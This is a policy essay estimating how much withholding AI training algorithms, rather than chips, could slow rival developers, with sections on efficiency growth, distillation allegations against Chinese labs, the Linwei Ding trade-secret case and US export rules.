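Suppose a leading developer has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 6, so its effective compute is 60. A rival with the same algorithms but one tenth of the chips has an effective compute of 6, which puts it behind by a factor of 10. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a rival with all 10 units but year-old algorithms has an efficiency of 1 and an effective compute of 10, which puts it behind by a factor of 6.

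In general, if efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, algorithms that are *L* years old cost a rival a factor of *gᴸ*. Old algorithms do as much damage as a tenfold shortage of chips when

*gᴸ = 10, or L = 1 ÷ log₁₀ g*

That is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, 1.3 years if *g* is 6, and 0.6 years if *g* is 60. The same figures apply to a rival that has a tenth of the leader's chips but receives every new algorithm immediately. With *g* at 6, it would reach the leader's present level in 1.3 years without buying another chip, although the leader would have advanced further by then.

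The formula covers only training, but developers also need chips to run finished models for customers and to test new ideas. The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for a small developer as for a large one. It also leaves out the possibility that a rival will invent its own algorithms, and doing so may require chips.

### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

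Researchers can't measure *g* directly, so they estimate it from released models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted text. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* about 2.8. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a *g* between about 2 and 5. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

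Predicting text is a narrow test of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models from the American company Meta. The models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so they show how much capability extra compute buys when the algorithms stay the same. The researchers described the relationship as

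*capability = k × ln(compute) + b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168 across the Llama families. This gives a *g* of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

That result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only 12 models. If the researchers had used only the Llama 2 family, *g* would have been about 4, and with only the Llama 3.1 family it would have been about 20. Their full range is 1 to 50.

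The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that worries that falling training costs could undermine controls on AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line implied a *g* of 16, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implied about 60. The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

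Individual lines ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, because a single unusual model can change a line greatly. Ho and Denain's team had tried much the same method and got a median of about 10, but considered that method less reliable than their main one. The full version of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter objected that developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. The author agreed that this was an important limitation.

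The post also gives the example of Alibaba, a Chinese company that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it had used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better, so in this case better methods made up for a tenfold difference in training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run. Alibaba had moved part of the computing from training to use, which helps a company that is short of chips only if it has enough to serve its customers.

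*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, which produced several of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. If *g* is 10, one year without new algorithms is as bad as a tenfold shortage of chips. Across the whole range, a tenfold shortage is equivalent to a delay of between seven months and a little over three years. The essay acknowledges that the 2024 estimate falsely assumed all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption might have made progress look much faster than it was.

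The best choice of *g* depends on what a government wants to delay. If it wants to keep a particular capability from a rival, such as skilled hacking, MIRI's figures are more relevant because they show how soon a developer with few chips could match an existing model. They are less suitable for comparing a rival with a leader that keeps improving, because catch-up progress includes help from the leader, such as the chance to train on the outputs of the leader's models.

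### Better algorithms or better data?

All these estimates count some gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's essay compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. If *g* is 10, efficiency improved about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The essay argues that better data explains much of the improvement. Early developers trained models on largely unsorted web text. Developers now filter that text, add material written by other models and pay specialist firms to produce examples. One of those firms, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

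This affects what a state would have to withhold. A competent programmer can use a new algorithm after reading a few pages about it. Someone who reads how to build a good set of training data still has to build it, so the data is more like a manufactured product than an idea. A rival that had read every paper might still train inefficient models for lack of good data. If so, the lag *L* in the formula is partly the age of the rival's data, and the rival could shorten it by buying data or paying people to write more.

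### Improvements that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold.

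They also compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. At small scale, the transformer was only 7.9 times more efficient, even with all the modern components they tested. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements outside these tests brought the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

Larger models gave a different result. When the researchers compared the two designs at a higher level of performance, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 to 29. They extended the trend to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated these gains:

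| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else in the estimate | About 2.6× |
| **Total** | **3,360×** |

The first two gains depend on scale. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and these two account for 88 per cent of the total.

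The extrapolation is long, because the biggest LSTM experiments used roughly a hundred thousand times less compute than the 2023 models. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, called this "heroically extrapolating." A small error in the slope would change the result a lot, and LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. The researchers did no experiments on training data and left out methods developed after 2023.

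If they are roughly right, however, the formula is misleading about old algorithms, because it assumes that each missing year reduces efficiency by the same factor. With *g* at 3, it gives a factor of about 730 for six missing years. On their figures, a developer that had an early transformer but none of the later improvements would have been about ten times less efficient than the leaders in 2023, while one that had never learned of the transformer would have been thousands of times less efficient.

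The Bucy task force had similarly wanted to deny rivals every key element of revolutionary advances while releasing smaller improvements over time. That policy would be hard to apply to AI because an advance that depends on scale can look modest in early experiments. By the time its value is clear, its inventors may have published it.

Improvements that grow with scale also make chips and ideas more valuable together. The switch to transformers brought a 29-fold gain in the larger of these experiments and perhaps a 352-fold gain for a well-equipped developer in 2023. The more chips a rival has, the more it would gain from learning such a method and lose by not knowing it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including restrictions on chip supply, may slow algorithmic progress.

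### Can a developer with few chips find its own methods?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of MIRI reached a different conclusion by examining how much compute researchers had used to develop new methods. He listed 36 innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and recorded how many operations a second the researchers' hardware could perform.

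About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible compute because they only rearranged calculations to run faster, although some of these still needed many chips for a short test.

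Barnett concluded from this that American export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. That is a lot for a university, but 10 to 100 times less than companies used to train the leading models of 2025.

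His count leaves out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and most of the later work testing whether a method kept its advantage in larger models. It also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would probably have designed smaller experiments, so some of the innovations may have needed less compute than their inventors used.

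The omission of later testing matters most. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's figures for the transformer, because a small team could invent it, but other researchers had to train much larger models to learn how valuable it was.

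A follower can avoid much of this expense. If the leader publishes a method or sells a successful product based on it, rivals know that the method works at scale and can concentrate on it, as Soviet bomb designers did with plutonium. A chip shortage therefore probably hinders a country more in making major new advances than in copying existing ones.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett identified in DeepSeek-V3. The other 12 came from elsewhere, mostly from papers that anyone could read. The count of five may be too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

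DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. This saves computation, which especially helps a company with limited hardware. DeepSeek also published detailed accounts of how it trained its models, so other developers could adopt the improvements.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used about a fifth as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. But DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of the 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

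The saving in compute alone implies that efficiency grew about 1.8-fold a year, but the true rate must have been well above that because the newer model was far more capable. This shows that a developer with restricted chips can benefit greatly from open research. The restrictions may still have held DeepSeek back, since it might have built a better model with more chips.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

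Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, and Chinese companies produce many of the other leading open-weight models. The best American models are mostly closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Comparisons between open and closed models therefore roughly indicate the gap between Chinese and American developers, though some open models are American.

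In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag can be longer for particular skills. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged behind closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested them on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it performed about as well as those released nearly seven months earlier. Through most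 of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026, and a later test supports this caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on offensive cyber tasks and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

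Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public tests underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, a measured lag of four months could really be seven or eight.

### Why a capability lag is not an algorithm lag

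Capability depends on chips as well as algorithms, so very different combinations of the two can produce the same lag. Even if the four-month figure is accurate, a rival's algorithms could be more or less than four months behind.

Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, close to the historical rate for notable models, and *g* is 3. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 2.3-fold in four months. A rival four months behind in capability therefore has 2.3 times less effective compute than the leader has today. The age of its algorithms depends on how many chips it has:

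| Rival's training compute | Rival's algorithms |
|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 9 months behind |
| 2.3 times less | Level with the leader's |
| 10 times less | 16 months ahead |

The last row is close to some real comparisons. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, although it calls the figure for GPT-5 speculative.

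Moonshot was probably not more than a year ahead of OpenAI in algorithms. It may have saved compute by training on the outputs of other companies' models, and it could learn from anything OpenAI and others had already shown to work. The tests may also miss some of GPT-5's advantages, and compute may have grown more slowly than fourfold in this period. A short lag is therefore compatible with a severe chip shortage, and it doesn't show how well a rival would do if cut off from foreign research and models.

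Training compute is also a poor guide to the cost of running a model. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices may mean that Chinese developers have learned to run their models on fewer chips, but companies can also accept smaller profits to win business.

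### How long can a leader keep an idea to itself?

On most estimates of *g*, the leader would have to keep its algorithmic improvements secret for seven months to two years to hurt a rival as much as a tenfold shortage of chips would. It would also have to protect nearly all of those improvements, including the ones its rivals could discover independently.

The record so far suggests that it is difficult to hold back a rival AI developer by withholding ideas. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the full method. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek-R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model four months later. Open developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, but doing so also required a very large training run, so missing ideas probably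 explain only part of that delay.

Four months without new algorithms sets a rival back by a factor of about 2 if *g* is 10, and about 4 if *g* is 60. Both are well below the factor of 10 from having a tenth of the leader's chips. If ideas keep spreading as fast as they have been, such a rival would be held back more by missing chips than by missing ideas. This could change if leading companies stopped publishing and closed off access to their models, or if one of them found another advance as large as the transformer and kept it secret.

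Reasoning models show how much a single idea can be worth until rivals have it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the method behind these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. By that estimate, during the four months before DeepSeek had the method, a developer without it was roughly as badly off as one that had lost nine tenths of its training chips. But reasoning models also need much more computation to answer each question, so DeepSeek then needed more chips to use the method widely.

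## Which lessons from weapons fail for AI algorithms?

Even rivals with good documents took years to build a bomb or a centrifuge plant, partly because weapons technology has features that slow its spread. Most of these features are weak or missing in AI algorithms, though several are present when a developer trains a very large model.

| Feature that slowed weapons programs | Does it hold for AI algorithms? | Example |
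|---|---|---|
| Hands-on teaching | In part: more useful for large models than small ones | Berkeley researchers reproduced the main effect of a published training method within days |
| Slow, costly testing | In part: small tests are cheap, full-size ones are not | A small test can take hours, a leading company's final training run months |
| Specialised materials | In part: most methods need few chips to invent but many to exploit | Eight chips would have been enough to develop about half of Barnett's 36 innovations |
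| Few holders | Mostly fails | Anyone can read how a transformer works |
| Long useful life | Mostly fails | A company allegedly copying Claude's answers switched to a new version within a day |
| Visible facilities | Fails for research, holds for large-scale training | Eight AI chips fit in one server |

### Teaching and testing

DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an example of how short an important algorithm can be. DeepSeek published it in February 2024 and later used it to train its reasoning model, R1. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the method compares each score with the rest of the group:

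*advantage = (answer's score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right. The right answer scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A programmer can write this step in a few dozen lines of code, and a small training program fits in a few pages.

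Unlike the early cyclotron builders, AI researchers can often do without a teacher, because free software libraries automate much of the skilled work, as PCR machines do. Within days of DeepSeek describing R1's training in January 2025, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced its main effect in a small model, which learned to check and correct its own attempts at a number puzzle. They reported spending about $30 on computing. The American government also couldn't have withheld GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, from China, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, invented it.

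AI algorithms are also easier to test than nuclear weapons. Weapons designers had to rely on simulations that they could check only occasionally. Dennis reports in *The Less Apparent Component* that 10 to 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the computer programs that predict explosions, not a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. An AI developer can test a real model, change one line of code and test it again the same afternoon, without anyone outside noticing.

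This advantage shrinks as models grow. Some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and others show their full value only at scale. A company can't afford many full-size training runs, so its engineers have to judge which results from small models to trust. Weapons designers make similar judgements, although an AI company gets more chances to correct its own.

### Materials, people and facilities

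A country without uranium can't make a bomb, even with a perfect design. A developer without many chips similarly can't train a leading model, but it can still do much of the research on algorithms. A research group with eight Nvidia H100s has only about 1 per cent of the computing power that a foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies before the American rule of November 2026 applies.

Governments can find large data centres more easily than small research groups. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that Commerce's rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting its chips among several buildings. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Heat probably revealed North Korea's secret centrifuge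 plant at Kangson, but a server with eight H100s uses only about as much power as three or four electric ovens.

Far more people understand leading AI methods than ever understood bomb design. The United States had only a few dozen good weapons designers, but the leading AI developers employ thousands of people, and many of them need access to the same code and documents.

### How long an idea stays useful

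A weapon design can stay useful for decades. Khan's customers paid for centrifuges based on a design that Urenco had abandoned in the 1970s. AI models become outdated much faster. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, the Chinese developer MiniMax was allegedly collecting answers from Anthropic's Claude when Anthropic released a new version, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

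AI methods go out of date quickly, which makes secrecy easier in one respect, because a company may need to protect a method for only a few months and stolen documents soon lose some of their value. It also makes export controls harder to use, because officials who need a year to define and list a method may finish after rivals have found a better one. Major advances are an exception. If Google's researchers had not published the transformer in 2017, keeping it secret could have been valuable for years.

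### What published papers leave out

Companies keep a good deal of know-how out of their papers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or training method. Even a paper that describes the algorithm fully may include little about how the developer chose its data or which settings kept a long training run stable.

Meta had difficulty building an open counterpart to GPT-3 in 2022, even though OpenAI had described GPT-3 in detail two years earlier. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart training by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they also had to go back to earlier versions of the model and change the settings. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on many tests but did worse on some. Meta published the engineers' logbook, so the next group could learn from their mistakes.

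Many outside researchers suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models depended on scoring each step of an argument or on searching through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek reported that it tried both while developing R1 and could not get either to work well enough. Knowing which approaches to skip saved Soviet bomb designers time, and it probably does the same for AI developers.

Companies also pay a great deal for experience. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was competing with Meta for those people, so the figure may be too high, but other reports also described enormous offers. Such offers reflect the value of talent and of depriving a competitor of it, as well as the value of tacit knowledge. Still, Meta would have had less reason to bid for people if it could have learned everything it needed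 from papers.

On this evidence, a lack of tacit knowledge delays AI developers too, but less than it delayed most weapons programs. Chinese companies had many engineers who had already trained large models, so they could quickly work out what they didn't know, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. A country without such engineers would probably take much longer.

### Five ways for know-how to reach a rival

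| Channel | What the rival gets | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method, and sometimes the code | Training data and practical judgement |
| Released weights | A working model it can copy and modify | The data and process that produced the model |
| Staff moves | Judgement, including knowledge of what failed | Chips, data and a good team |
| Theft | Internal documents, code or weights | People who can explain and update them |
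| Distillation | Examples of how a model answers | The original developer's methods |

Published research and released weights reach everyone at once. Employees who change jobs spread knowledge to fewer companies, but they can bring knowledge that nobody has written down, as captured German and Austrian scientists did when they took their centrifuge design out of the Soviet Union. Changing jobs is also usually legal. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

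Lu Qi's career illustrates how freely experienced people have moved between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the Chinese internet company Baidu recruited Lu, a former Microsoft executive, in 2017 to oversee its AI work. He left after a year and set up the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. When Y Combinator abandoned the branch, his team continued as MiraclePlus, which has since backed several promising Chinese AI and robotics companies. A list of controlled algorithms would not have covered what he knew about running an AI business.

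### The distillation allegations of 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The practice is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for building competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking these rules on an industrial scale. OpenAI told a House committee that month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) describes a later letter from Anthropic to two senators. Further accusations followed in the autumn.

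| Reported | Accuser | Accused | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Systematic collection of its models' outputs |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts from April to June |
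| September 2026 | Anthropic | Several developers, including Z.AI and Moonshot | Nearly 200 million exchanges |
| By December 2026 | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot | An attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning |

We can't add these figures because the September total may include some of the earlier exchanges. TechInformed gives February totals of more than 13 million for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot, so DeepSeek's share must have been small.

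The low average use per account helps explain why the activity was hard to spot. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges come to about 1,150 per account over three months, or 13 a day. An ordinary programmer could easily use Claude that often.

Moonshot has repeatedly rejected the accusations (Reuters, *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*) and attributes the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Some researchers said in July that there was no good evidence for the claims about that model (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Chinese officials told American counterparts the same month that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm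 commitments.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect most of its records. It linked some of the traffic to Moonshot partly because details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the match is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, but we can't tell from it how much the answers improved Moonshot's models.

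### How much does distillation help?

The Bucy task force's main argument for decontrolling products was that buyers seldom learn much from them. That argument fails for AI models. A customer who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train another model, which can gain part of the first model's ability even though the answers don't reveal how the first was built.

Fairly small sets of one model's answers can be useful for training another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was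 being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. But the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral. The best evidence would be what happens when Chinese developers can no longer get answers from American models, and events in late 2026 provided a rough test.

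OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil by the time Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new limits on foreign computing could push the release into 2027. If the safeguards did contribute to the delay, distillation had been saving Z.AI time, but we can't tell how much. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models around three or four times its size because of a new design.

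Distillation and computing seem to matter at different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would have a quicker effect because it disrupts post-training, in which developers refine an existing model for particular tasks. Limits on computing matter more for pretraining, the long run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. A person familiar with Moonshot's work said that losing all foreign computing could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. So distillation helps a developer get more from its chips but can't fully replace them.

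### The Linwei Ding case

Theft can supply the internal details that papers and a model's answers leave out. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists what they covered:

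- Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built around graphics processors
- software that lets chips communicate and carry out tasks
- software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models
- a custom network card for those supercomputers

These files described how to build and run the systems used to train AI, rather than a new training algorithm, so they were closer to the manufacturing know-how that the Bucy task force wanted to protect. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that Google intended some of the chip designs to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

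Reports differ on how much Ding took, possibly because they count different sets of files. NDTV Profit reports that prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages at the trial. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury still convicted him, but the argument is consistent with the general difficulty of limiting AI know-how to a few people.

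While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In a November 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Zhisuan cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." Ding was selling his experience as well as the contents of the files. Khan had offered Pakistan a similar combination, but he had years to build a program, whereas American prosecutors charged Ding within about a year of his founding Zhisuan. The case therefore provides little evidence of how far the files would have taken a capable company.

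In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He upheld the trade-secret convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, about twice the top of the recommended range. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing, and the Justice Department is appealing the partial acquittal.

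The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related organisations in October. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company, which MiraclePlus denies. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

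### The rule on model weights

The American government's most direct attempt to control trained models was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Exporters would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most countries. The rule exempted models whose weights the developer had published, so a company could have released a model's weights to everyone without a licence, even though it would have needed one to sell them privately to a customer in most countries.

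The rule would have done little about algorithms or distillation. It restricted a model's weights, but a foreign customer could still have queried the model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would burden American companies and hold back innovation. The government formally cancelled it in November 2026.

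Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, finds that other American controls on AI software were narrow and applied only to specialised closed models. She thinks agencies held back because broader controls would not work. The Washington think tank FDD is more optimistic about controls in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), and lists "model know-how" among the points where the United States could block China. But it also calls computing power China's binding constraint, and most of its evidence concerns chips.

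### Foreign employees and published work

Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip company may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on an advanced design.

The rule has two large gaps for AI. It covers only technology that is already controlled, and the Commerce Control List has no general entry for training algorithms. It also treats permanent residents like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, a year before he began taking files, so Google would not have needed a licence to show them to him. Sending controlled files to China would still have required a licence.

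The regulations also don't cover published work, so an American company can lawfully exempt most algorithms from export controls by publishing them. Ending this exemption would revive the unresolved free-speech dispute over encryption code, and rivals would keep the papers they already have.

### Laboratory security and limits on distillation

Companies can protect weights better than ideas, partly because weights take up far more data. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 3 terabytes. If a company limited outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need about 28 days to copy them. A one-page description of an algorithm might be 3 kilobytes, a billion times smaller, and could be copied in a few thousandths of a second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 to protect its weights, but such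 limits can't stop an engineer from remembering an idea.

Google's security did not stop Ding for about a year. According to the original indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He also had an intern scan his badge so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China. Closer monitoring might have caught him sooner, but it would also have meant watching thousands of honest employees.

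Anthropic has changed its products to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) describes a feature that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits could help them extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also separated its models from each other more strictly. These measures seem to have made copying harder without ending it. One person told Reuters that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to use. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't prevent copying by closing accounts, because a rival can run the model on its own computers and collect as many answers as it likes.

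The American government relied mainly on warnings. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade restrictions against companies that carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

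### Costs to research and recruitment

Cremean explains that before officials control an emerging technology, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to consider its development abroad, the control's effect on its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. Most training algorithms are poor candidates for control on all three counts. Chinese developers invent important methods themselves, American researchers build on each other's papers and on Chinese ones, and a method can spread through a short conversation. An unpublished advance as large as the transformer would be a better candidate, if officials could recognise it in time.

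Secrecy hinders research even if companies choose it themselves. University researchers can't easily check or improve methods they can't read about, and they have too few chips to rediscover those that depend on scale. In 1982 the Corson panel similarly expected secrecy to slow American research. Nobody has measured how much secrecy would hinder AI research, but the harm would probably grow with the number of methods controlled.

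The harm to recruitment could be larger. According to MacroPolo, an American think tank, about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. If the government put training algorithms on its control list, companies would need licences before many Chinese employees could do ordinary work. Some companies would stop hiring them, and some researchers would leave and take what they had learned with them.

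A scientist has taken weapons know-how to a rival country before. In 1950 the American government withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It kept him in the country for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date, and then let him leave for China. There he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.
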